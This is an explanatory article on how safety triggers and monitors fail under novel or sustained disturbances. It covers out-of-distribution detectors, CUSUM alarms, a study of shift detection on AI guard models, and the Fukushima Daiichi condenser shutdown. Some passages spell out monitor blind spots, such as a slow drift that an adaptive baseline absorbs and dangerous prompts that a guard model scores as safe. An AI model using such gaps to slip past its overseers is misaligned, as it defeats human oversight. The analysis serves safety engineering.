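# The reliability of AI monitoring and shutdown triggers under novel, sustained disturbances

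## What a safety trigger does and what it assumes

A safety trigger is a rule that starts a protective action when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Triggers shut down nuclear reactors, pull aircraft up before they hit the ground, call nurses to a bedside and stop driverless cars. AI developers use them too. A second program scores what an AI system reads or writes, and a high score raises an alert, blocks the output or halts the system. Engineers choose the signal, the threshold and the action with particular failures in mind. Problems arise when a disturbance differs in kind from the ones they planned for, or lasts longer.

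The monitor turns observations into a score or judgement about danger, and the trigger is the rule that acts on it. Protection is poor if the threshold is badly placed, even when the monitor is good, or if the score doesn't change when it should, however sensible the threshold.

### Four questions about a sprinkler

Suppose a smoke detector controls the sprinkler valve in a storeroom. (Most sprinkler heads instead open on their own when heat bursts a glass bulb.) If a cardboard box catches fire, smoke rises into the detector and scatters a beam of light. When the scattered light passes a fixed value, a circuit closes and the valve opens. Water then falls on the box until somebody turns it off or the tank runs dry.

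Every step rests on an assumption. The fire has to make smoke, and the smoke has to reach the ceiling. The reading has to cross the line while the fire is still small enough for water to put out. The valve must open with pressure behind it, and the water must last longer than the fire. Whether the storeroom survives comes down to four questions, which apply just as well to a reactor or a language model:

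1. Is the disturbance visible in the monitored signal?
2. Does the threshold fire in time?
3. Does the protective action follow?
4. Does the resulting state stay safe for as long as the disturbance lasts?

A safety trigger works only if all four links in the chain hold. If each link holds 95% of the time, given that the links before it held, the whole chain holds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Backup safeguards help less than they seem to. Two detectors that each miss one fire in 100 will both miss the same fire once in 10,000, provided their misses are independent. That figure no longer holds if both draw power from one cable and the fire burns through it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason.

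Even choosing the signal to monitor can be hard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) starts with an easy case, an industrial robot that must not hit people. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. This rule doesn't work on a street, because a simple laser reading doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every object would hardly get anywhere. Raw camera pixels don't solve the problem either, since no single pixel value means "pedestrian". So the monitor has to check the learned model that finds pedestrians in the picture, and measuring whether that model is right is much harder than measuring a distance.

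### Errors, delays and safe states

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which a trigger fires. Recall is the share of dangerous cases on which it fires; the rest are misses. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ greatly. If the storeroom has 10,000 ordinary days and 10 days with a fire, a false alarm rate of 1 percent gives 100 false alarms, and a recall of 90 percent gives nine true ones. So 100 of the 109 alarms, or about 92 percent, are false.

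Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed detections, so neither rate is useful without the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore asks designers to specify a false alarm rate at a stated recall, rather than "a robust detector".

Neither figure measures detection delay, the time between the start of a disturbance and the alarm. A detector that catches every fire, but ten minutes late, has a recall of 100 percent and may save nothing. Delay therefore needs to be measured separately, with its own mathematics for signals that rise gradually.

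A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, for a stated time and in stated surroundings. A lift stopped between floors is in a safe state for an hour, but not for two days, because the passengers have no water, and not at all if the building is on fire.

A fail-safe design moves to a presumed safe state when a part or its power supply fails. In a lift, for example, springs clamp the brakes shut and an electric current holds them open, so a power cut stops the lift. A fail-operational design keeps an essential function running after a failure. An airliner has to keep flying when one engine stops, because shutting everything down in flight would not make it safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, notes that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical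 contact with something.

### Alerts, handovers and shutdowns

An alert does not change what the machine does, so protection depends on the people who receive it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the usual reasons this fails: the deviation is noticed too late, or the operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Ferreira and colleagues found that the typical study of machine-learning monitors ends with the monitor raising a flag and does not address what should happen next.

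A handover passes control to a person or to a simpler controller. Engineers can check a simpler controller more thoroughly than a large neural network, but it still needs to know where the obstacles are. In a machine that steers by camera, that information usually comes from a learned model, which may be the part suspected of failing. A human driver doesn't depend on that model, but may have only a second or two to work out what is going on.

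A shutdown stops the function altogether. It requires the least action from people when it happens, but it depends the most on the surroundings being safe for a stopped system. Ferreira and colleagues mention emergency braking on a highway, where the trigger fires and the brakes work, but the car is left standing in fast traffic. The usual measures of detection count this as a success.

### New in kind, or too long

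The design basis of a safety system is the set of events, with their severity and duration, that engineers built it to withstand. A disturbance can fall outside the design basis if it is a different kind of event, is more severe, or lasts longer than the events in that set.

A novel disturbance differs in kind from those that the engineers used to design, train or calibrate the trigger. For example, a faulty heater in the storeroom may leak carbon monoxide, which can kill but makes no smoke, so the smoke reading doesn't change. A sustained disturbance lasts longer than the trigger or its protective action can handle. An ordinary paper fire deep in a stack of pallets may still be burning when the water tank runs dry, even though everything worked until then. A large battery pack can cause a disturbance that is both novel and sustained, because it may vent flammable gas before there is much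 smoke and may catch fire again hours after the water has put it out.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Detecting carbon monoxide takes a better sensor, while a fire that outlasts the water tank calls for a bigger tank, and neither fix helps with the other problem. A long disturbance can also escape detection if it changes slowly enough to shift the baseline from which the alarm measures. Facing both problems at once is worse than facing each separately. If a disturbance is familiar but lasts too long, the alarm has sounded and people can fetch more water. They also still have their reserves when they notice a disturbance that is new but short. With the battery pack, the warning comes late and the tank is already empty when the fire comes back.

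Third, a disturbance can fall outside the design basis by exceeding the maximum severity the designers assumed, even if it is familiar and brief. Hodge and colleagues give the example of more rain or fog than the designers of an autonomous machine thought possible.

### When the data change

For a monitor that has learned from examples, the statistical counterpart of "new in kind" is a distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. Here *x* is the input, such as a camera image, and *y* is the right answer, such as "pedestrian".

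In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for each input is unchanged (*p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* does not). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then runs at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be classified as pedestrians.

In a semantic shift a new category appears, for which none of the model's possible answers is correct. A dog runs across the road, and the model has no category for dogs. (Usage is untidy. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for familiar things with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a model that learned in summer. Most other authors use it for new categories.)

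An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a monitor for such shifts. It scores how familiar each input is, and the trigger rejects any input that scores below a threshold. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image detectors, takes the common view that a detector should flag only new categories, because a decent classifier should be able to handle a dim photograph. On that view, flagging the night-time pedestrian is a false alarm, and failing to flag the dog is a miss.

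Detectors often wrongly rate sketches of familiar things as stranger than photographs of new things. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested nine detectors on 13 image classifiers. They hand-picked 31,807 photographs from 637 categories absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of a thousand categories, so that the pictures looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs and only the contents were new. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random new-category image as stranger than a random familiar one. A score of 50 percent is no better than chance. When the familiar images were ordinary photographs, the best detector reached 80.7 percent. When they were sketches, all nine detectors fell below 50 percent, scoring between 26.3 and 46.4.

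A less drastic change than a sketch can also lower a detector's familiarity rating. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich, with 98 percent confidence. But one detector, which had rated the original photograph more familiar than 99 percent of the new-category images, rated the zoomed version more familiar than only 61.4 percent of them.

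Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs. A classifier is trained only to learn features that separate its own categories. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training pictures reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance (0.5). The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much like cats. Detectors that rely on the classifier's uncertainty have a related flaw, because they measure uncertainty about which label fits. The classifier may show no uncertainty about an aeroplane that shares a few features with cats.

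The false alarms have a different cause. Noise, blur or snow changes the features of every image, but the detector keeps judging them by the same standard. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 such corruptions, at high strength, to both familiar and new images. With the threshold set to classify 95 percent of one group correctly, the simplest detector misclassified 44.64 percent of the other group on clean images and 71.57 percent on corrupted ones. Some detectors that store statistics from the training data did far worse, including ViM, whose AUROC fell from 87.6 percent to 30.28 percent.

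The researchers' fix keeps a running average of the images that seem familiar and another of those that seem new, updates both with each batch, and scores every image by its position between the two. This cuts the error from 71.57 to 19.16 percent, which suggests that a lasting covariate shift is solvable when the detector can track it. But the main tests favored the method. Half of each batch consisted of new-category images, nearly always from a single source, and the AUROC fell to 68.08 percent when the researchers mixed all five sources. They also report that tracking still works when only one image in a hundred is new, given a stable start. The method would have very little to average if a danger appeared only once in a million inputs.

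Researchers also disagree about whether covariate shift should be called harmless. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum, from benign corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. In thick enough fog, for example, the right answer may still be "pedestrian", but the image no longer contains the information needed to tell. Ferreira and colleagues would ask only whether the model's answer is wrong, not whether the input is strange, since some strange inputs do no harm and some ordinary ones do. For safety, that seems the better criterion. When Yang and colleagues scored all nine detectors this way, the oldest and simplest, which uses only the classifier's own confidence, came first in every comparison.

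### What a test can cover

Measuring recall requires dangerous cases, so to measure it on novel dangers, researchers have to choose the disturbances in advance. Ferreira and colleagues report that, for new categories, researchers either combine two image collections that share no labels or withhold some of one collection's categories from the model. For covariate shifts, they add artificial noise to pictures or change the weather in a driving simulator. Tests of text monitors can similarly withhold whole types of failure.

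Withholding some failures from a detector's training is still worth doing, because testing on them shows much more about how it copes with unfamiliar problems than testing on familiar failures does. But the result may not carry over to other unfamiliar problems. Li and colleagues selected the 32 directions in a network's internal features that were best for detecting one set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two other unfamiliar sets. The best features to monitor depend on the danger, and a designer has to choose them before it occurs.

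Budgets and schedules limit how long a test runs, even though extending one looks easy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists test duration and the range of scenarios among the limits on physical testing. The owner of the storeroom can burn paper, wood and oil under the detector and leave one of the fires going all night. If the trigger passes, its recall is known only for those three fuels and that one night.

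## How alarm thresholds respond to slow and lasting changes

A signal can drift to a dangerous level without any single reading looking unusual. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a minute. In ordinary conditions the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm fires when a reading exceeds 3. An ordinary reading has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding 3, so the alarm fires falsely about once in 741 readings, or roughly twice a day.

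A fault then raises the average to 0.5 and keeps it there. Each reading now has a 0.0062 probability of setting off the alarm, because it has to land 2.5 standard deviations above the new average. The alarm takes 161 readings to fire on average, or nearly three hours, and one time in ten it takes more than 370 readings. The rule uses only the current reading, so the hundredth reading after the change is no more likely to trigger the alarm than the first.

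(Many published tables give 370 and 155 readings where this example has 741 and 161. JMP, a statistics package, does so in its comparison of alarm rules, because its alarm also fires on readings below −3.)

### Adding up small excesses

A fixed threshold ignores most of the information in those 161 readings. A single reading of 0.5 is unremarkable, but an average of 0.5 over forty readings would be very unusual in ordinary conditions, because that average has a standard deviation of only 0.16. For small changes that persist, lecture slides by Bourazas recommend the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

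The rule follows from asking how strongly each reading favours "the average has risen to d" over "the average is still 0". The answer is the ratio of the two bell curves at the reading x, and the logarithm of that ratio is d(x − d/2). Readings above d/2 therefore count as evidence for a change, and readings below it count against. If the readings are independent, the logarithms add up, so the evidence that a change began at a particular reading is the sum from that reading onward. Nobody knows when the change began, so the rule uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. This doesn't require a search through the whole history. Whenever the running sum drops below zero, the readings so far favour "no change yet", and the rule starts again from zero. Dividing by d and writing k for d/2 gives

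Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h.

With k = 0.5, the sum loses half a point per reading in ordinary conditions and keeps falling back to zero. According to tables from the software company SAS, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm once every 931 readings on average and takes an average of 38 readings to detect the shift of 0.5. (A two-sided version, which also detects falls, takes the same 38 readings but gives a false alarm once every 465.) So the CUSUM is about four times as fast as the fixed threshold and has fewer false alarms.

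Even that comparison understates how well a CUSUM can detect a shift of 0.5, because k = 0.5 is the best choice for a shift of 1. At a shift of 0.5, the average gain per reading is then zero, so the sum reaches 5 only through random variation. Setting k = 0.25 and h = 8 suits the smaller shift better and gives almost the same false alarm rate as the fixed threshold. The figures below are average numbers of readings until a one-sided alarm. The CUSUM columns come from SAS, and the fixed-threshold column follows from the normal distribution.

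| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Fixed threshold of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 741 | 931 | 737 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

A fixed threshold detects a shift of 3 standard deviations sooner than a CUSUM does, which is a reason to run both. Raising the CUSUM's alarm limit h from 5 to 6, with k = 0.5, increases the average gap between false alarms from 931 readings to 2,553, but increases the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation only from 10.4 readings to 12.4.

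Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible when false alarms have to be very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required gap between false alarms, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains. But these proofs assume that the designer knows the distribution of readings both before and after the change. With a novel disturbance, nobody knows the distribution after the change, so the designer has to guess k.

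The designer can also be wrong about the first distribution, and a rule that detects small lasting changes will also react to small lasting errors about what is normal. For example, if the ordinary average is 0.25 but the designer assumed it was 0, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 gives a false alarm once in 142 readings.

### A baseline that follows the readings

One remedy is to let the monitor estimate the ordinary level as it goes:

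mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − mₜ₋₁).

Here m is the baseline, and λ sets how far it moves towards each new reading. With λ = 0.05, it moves a twentieth of the way. The alarm monitors the residual, which is the new reading minus the old baseline.

If the readings jump from 0 to 0.5 and there is no noise, the first residual is 0.5. The baseline then moves up to 0.025, so the next residual is 0.475, and each one after that is 95% of the one before. After n updates, the residual from a step of size d is d(1 − λ)ⁿ. It halves about every 14 readings. After 45 readings only a tenth is left, so the monitor treats 0.5 as close to normal even though the readings haven't come back down.

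A CUSUM on the residuals doesn't solve this. With k = 0.25, only the first 14 residuals exceed k, and together they raise the sum by about 1.6, while the threshold is 8. The alarm will sound only if noise happens to add the remaining 6.4 or so in those few minutes.

A steady climb is worse. Suppose the readings rise by r each time. Between one residual and the next, the reading gains r and the baseline gains λ times the old residual, so

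new residual = (1 − λ) × old residual + r.

The residual settles at r/λ, where λ times the residual equals r. With r = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, it settles at 0.2 and stays near there even as the level moves by 10 standard deviations over 1,000 readings. An alarm on residuals above 3 would fire about three times in those readings, compared with once or twice if nothing were happening, and nobody would recognize a disaster from so small a difference.

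The same climb is easy to detect with a fixed baseline. The alarm is more likely than not to have fired by the 100th reading, and by the 300th, half of all readings exceed the threshold.

A CUSUM on the residuals accumulates evidence only if r/λ is greater than k, so it has no upward drift during any climb slower than kλ per reading. For k = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, this blind spot covers climbs of up to 0.025 standard deviations per reading, or 25 standard deviations in 1,000 readings. Someone could therefore hide a large change by making it slowly enough. A smaller λ narrows the blind spot, but the baseline then takes longer to adjust to harmless changes. A second alarm could fire if the baseline m leaves a permitted range, but setting that range requires knowing how far the ordinary level can safely move, which nobody knows for many AI systems.

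### A baseline that stays put

A frozen baseline treats even harmless lasting changes as possible dangers. If a chatbot's users start writing longer prompts, or a new group of customers arrives, the average score may rise permanently by 0.5. The fixed threshold then fires every 161 readings on average, and the CUSUM with k = 0.5 every 38, until somebody resets the baseline. Hospital sepsis alerts had a similar problem during the Covid-19 pandemic.

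A model's scores can stay the same while the actual risk behind them changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. In a hospital where 20% do, the model may underestimate the risk, so a threshold set at "30% risk" no longer corresponds to an actual risk of 30%. The paper also cites a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates, which a check of the ranking alone would have missed.

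### Ten dangerous sessions in a million

The discussion so far concerns changes in the whole stream of readings, but AI developers also want to find individual dangerous sessions, which may be so rare that they barely affect the average. Suppose an AI service handles a million sessions, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all ten dangerous sessions, 99% of its alarms will be false. Reviewing all the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours.

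Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more dangerous sessions. If harmless sessions score like the ordinary readings above and dangerous ones average 4 instead of 0, a threshold of 3.09 gives the 0.1% false alarm rate and catches about eight of the ten dangerous sessions. Reducing false alarms to ten in total requires a threshold of about 4.26, which catches only four. A second check on the flagged sessions does better. One with a 1% false alarm rate would cut the 1,000 false alarms to ten, unless the same odd but harmless phrasings trigger both monitors.

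A CUSUM over all the sessions would not help here, because ten sessions that score 4 points higher raise the average of a million sessions by 0.00004, far below any workable k. Accumulating scores within one long session or one account is more promising, because dangerous activity can account for a large share of those readings.

### Setting the threshold from past scores

These calculations assume a bell curve, which real scores seldom follow. Conformal calibration works for a distribution of any shape. For example, the threshold can be set at the highest score among 999 past sessions that people have checked and found harmless. If the next harmless session is of the same kind, each of the 1,000 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the new score exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000.

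With n past scores and a permitted false alarm rate ε, the threshold is the score in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Small error rates require a lot of data. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 checked sessions. The bound applies to the average rate over all harmless sessions, so a small group of users may have a much higher rate. It does not limit missed detections. Bounding those requires a collection of dangerous sessions, and most developers have too few.

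The "equally likely" step in the argument holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. If harmless scores drift up by 0.5 after calibration, the new score is more likely than the old ones to be the highest, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the running example, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.48%, or from 1,000 false alarms to 4,800. People most want the guarantee during sustained disturbances, but these break exchangeability almost by definition.

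### A test on four guard models

A guard model is trained to classify another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a statistical alarm could detect when the prompts reaching a guard model had changed. It used two small guard models (a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two with 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma).

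Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages placed inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 95% of the early scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at 0.1 is 35 percentage points. To set the threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 harmless streams, recorded the largest gap in each and used the 97th percentile of those gaps.

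In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm fired after the switch and did not fire on a matching harmless stream. With the 100-score window, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to fire. The alarm fired on every shifted stream. The other 106 runs failed because it fired before the switch, on the harmless stream, or both.

The delay depended heavily on the combination of guard model and shift, so a delay measured on one guard model is a poor predictor of the delay on another. With Llama Guard's scores, it took 69.6 prompts to detect the paraphrases but only 27.9 to detect the optimised strings. With DeBERTa's, the figures were 28.4 and 36.5. The longest delay was 93.9 prompts, for Llama Guard with Singlish.

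This test was easy in one respect, because the streams went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Leong states that the alarm measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A flaw in the set-up illustrates the difference. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 long texts, yet the alarm still fired on those streams.

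The false alarm rates, 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the guard model, also look better than they are because they apply to a single stream of 500 prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a day would process 2,000 such streams and have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. Leong also drew the calibration streams and the harmless test streams from the same pool of prompts, so the test was not independent of the calibration.

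Slower and fainter changes took much longer to detect. When paraphrases gradually replaced harmless prompts over 200 prompts, DeBERTa's average delay was 210 prompts, and one stream in ten went undetected. Leong also simulated lasting contamination, with a small, constant share of harmful prompts. The sliding window needed a share of 20% to catch at least 80% of streams. A CUSUM did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts, about 37 of them harmful. At 12%, the CUSUM caught every stream after an average of 88 prompts, while the window caught 55% after 1,421. This advantage is consistent with the table of waiting times, but the simulation used artificial scores modelled on one guard model and started each detector at the moment the contamination began.

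The frozen baseline did worse on real traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the window's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The CUSUM fired on every harmless stream in one run, but in another its false alarm rate barely rose, from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim for the CUSUM. The first result isn't surprising, because a CUSUM reacts sharply to a wrong baseline.

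When Leong used only dangerous prompts that DeBERTa had already scored as "safe", an alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. There were only 22 such prompts, so the exact rate means little, but the misses have a clear cause. If the guard model gives a dangerous prompt the same score as a harmless one, no statistic computed from those scores can separate them.

The study is a single-author preprint, and the current version contains nineteen corrections to the previous one, some of which withdraw claims. Leong reran all 800 runs after fixing an error in the detector, and the detection rate changed from 86.6% to 86.8%, so that result at least seems robust.

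### Recalibrating without fresh labels

Once an alarm shows that a guard model's scores have shifted, the model's old error rates no longer apply. Checking new sessions by hand takes time, so the operator may want to recalibrate from the unlabelled stream. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this for a covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. Their method weights each old, labelled example by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were before. If Singlish prompts are five times as common as before, each old Singlish example counts five times.

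Leong tried a version of this on the guard models. The method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels, which is designed to include the true label 90% of the time. The system abstains when the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither. After the switch to paraphrases, DeBERTa's sets included the true label only 39.5% of the time. Reweighting raised that to 78.5%.

For the other three guard models, reweighting did almost nothing. The weights come from a second classifier that learns to tell old prompts from new ones using the guard model's internal features. With hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred prompts, it separated the two groups perfectly. Every old example therefore got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting, and no error message appeared. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights mostly fixed this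 for the jailbreak prompts, raising Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%. But Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, and a system that abstains on everything would score 100%. The old examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift.

Even a perfect version can restore the false alarm rate without restoring recall. In the running example, suppose the average score rises by 0.5 and the operator moves the threshold from 3 to 3.5. The false alarm rate returns to one in 741, with no labels needed. If the dangerous sessions' scores also rose by 0.5, from an average of 4 to 4.5, the monitor still catches 84% of them. If their average stayed at 4, it now catches 69%. With ten dangerous sessions in a million, the stream of scores looks the same in both cases.

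Recalibrating the alarm threshold on unlabelled traffic can restore the false alarm rate if nearly all the traffic is harmless. Otherwise, the new danger becomes part of the baseline. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments, where harmless drift would otherwise keep setting off the alarm. But a rolling baseline follows the readings, so it can also absorb a slow rise in danger. Leong did not compare the guard models under gradual harmless drift.

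A few labels help less here than in a hospital, where a patient's outcome eventually shows whether the alert was right. If ten sessions in a million are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Labelling only the sessions that set off the alarm is far more efficient, but it can't show what the monitor missed. Operators can estimate current recall by planting known dangerous sessions in the traffic and counting how many the monitor catches, but the estimate covers only the kinds of danger they thought to plant.

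## Fukushima Daiichi: a successful shutdown and a power loss longer than planned for

Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, were running when an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The shutdown trigger detected the shaking, and about a minute later all the control rods were in and the chain reactions had stopped. The earthquake also cut off all outside power to the station, and the emergency diesel generators started automatically. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the company that ran the station, the shift supervisor at unit 1 thought the reactor was on its way to a routine cold shutdown.

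Then a tsunami flooded the buildings. Unit 1 lost its generators at 15:37 and its batteries almost immediately after. The trigger had fired in time and the reactor had shut down, but a stopped reactor is safe only while its fuel is being cooled.

### Heat after shutdown

Control rods stop uranium atoms from splitting in a chain reaction. They have no effect on the radioactive fragments of atoms that have already split, which keep decaying and giving off heat. A standard approximation, which goes back to work by Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, puts this decay heat at

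P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown in seconds, and T is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds.

Unit 1 produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full output. Assuming it had run steadily for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds and the second term in the brackets is 0.0316. An hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds and the first term is 0.1944. The difference, 0.1628, times 0.066 gives 1.07% of full output, or roughly 15 megawatts. After a day, the first term is 0.1030 and the heat is 6.5 megawatts. After a week, the heat is about 3.5 megawatts. Some textbooks use 0.062 instead of 0.066, so these figures are approximate. The heat falls slowly because the exponent is small, so waiting ten times as long reduces the first term by only 37%.

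Fifteen megawatts of heat boils away about 36 tonnes of water an hour at the reactor's operating pressure. In TEPCO's simulation of unit 1, the water fell to the top of the fuel about three hours after the earthquake, and fuel damage began about an hour later. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, cites another simulation, in which damage began at about 18:00.

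### A cooling system without a pump

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which can cool the reactor without a pump. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a large tank of water and condenses, and gravity returns the condensed water to the reactor. The water in the tank gradually boils off and escapes outdoors as clean steam. The tank lasts about ten hours without a refill according to TEPCO, or about eight according to the American Nuclear Society.

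Condensers A and B each had four motorised valves. Valves 1 and 2 were on the pipe carrying steam up, and valves 3 and 4 were on the pipe bringing water back. On standby only valve 3 was closed, so opening it started the cooling. Valves 1 and 4, inside the reactor's containment vessel, ran on alternating current (AC) from the grid or the diesel generators. Valves 2 and 3, outside it, ran on direct current (DC) from the batteries.

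Both condensers started automatically at 14:52. At 15:03 the operators closed valves 3A and 3B because, according to TEPCO, the reactor was cooling faster than the 55°C an hour their manual allowed. They then controlled the pressure with condenser A alone, opening valve 3A for about two minutes at a time. They closed that valve for the third time at 15:34, three minutes before the generators failed.

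### When a flooded panel looks like a broken pipe

If a condenser pipe broke, steam would pour out of the reactor, so the designers installed a monitor for breaks. It compares the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. Fast-flowing steam increases the difference, and when the difference is large enough to indicate a break, the trigger closes all four valves of that condenser.

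The problem was how the monitor signalled its result. The Nuclear Regulation Authority explains that a direct current normally flows through the detection circuit and stops when a break is detected. The current also stops if the circuit loses power, so the trigger responds to a flooded electrical panel exactly as it would to a broken pipe.

This was a reasonable fail-safe choice for a pipe break. With other cooling available, losing a condenser does little harm, while an open break could drain the reactor. But in a blackout, the condenser may be the only cooling left. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the closing action "fail-dangerous" in that situation.

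A milder version of the same fault had occurred 50 minutes earlier. When the power lines failed, the instruments briefly lost power, and TEPCO thinks this produced a false signal of a break in the main steam pipes. The false signal did little harm because the generators started and the condensers took over the cooling.

The condenser valves also needed electricity to close. If every circuit had lost power at once, the valves would have stayed where they were. But the detection circuit's power supply was in a basement that flooded, while the supply for the circuit that sends the closing signal was in a dry room above. The valve motors drew power from other panels. A valve takes up to 15 or 20 seconds to close, so the motors only had to keep power that much longer than the detection circuit. The table shows where the valves probably ended up, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

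| Valve | Motor power | Condenser A after the flood | Condenser B after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steam up) | AC | Unknown | Probably open |
| 2 (steam up) | DC | Closed by the trigger | Closed by the trigger |
| 3 (water back) | DC | Already closed by operators at 15:34 | Already closed by operators at 15:03 |
| 4 (water back) | AC | Unknown | Probably open |

The best evidence that the trigger fired comes from valves 2A and 2B. A data recorder showed both open at 15:36:59, and later evidence showed that both had closed, although no operator had closed them.

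Unit 1 lost its condensers partly because of the trigger and partly because the operators had just closed valve 3A as part of the normal cycle and couldn't reopen it without battery power. If the flood had come while valve 3A was open, the closure of valve 2A would still have stopped the cooling.

### What investigators still dispute

A commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, rejected the idea that the trigger had closed the valves. It argued that AC power also runs the battery charger, so DC power could not have failed while AC power could still drive the motors. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replied that a flooded DC panel cuts off the supply even if the charger works. DC power could therefore have failed first, although exactly when the panels failed is unknown. The country's science council, SCJ (2017), also estimated that the valves were almost completely closed and that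 the condensers did not work after the flood.

The commission also suspected that the earthquake had cracked a pipe, in which case the reactor would have been losing water before the tsunami arrived. The Nuclear Regulation Authority found no sign of a leak in the plant's data. It calculated that any leak before the tsunami could have released at most 2.3 tonnes in ten hours, while the commission had suggested tens of tonnes.

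The operators' reason for stopping the condensers at 15:03 is less certain. Several told the commission that they had been checking for a leak, because the pressure was falling quickly, rather than following the 55°C limit. The regulator could not examine their testimony because the parliamentary library refused to release it.

### Misleading signs at unit 1

At 18:18 some battery power returned, and lamps in the control room showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators worked out that the loss of power had probably set off the pipe-break signal, so they opened both valves. Steam came out of the condenser's vent and then stopped. Worried that the condenser's tank had run dry, they closed valve 3A again at 18:25 and did not reopen it until 21:30.

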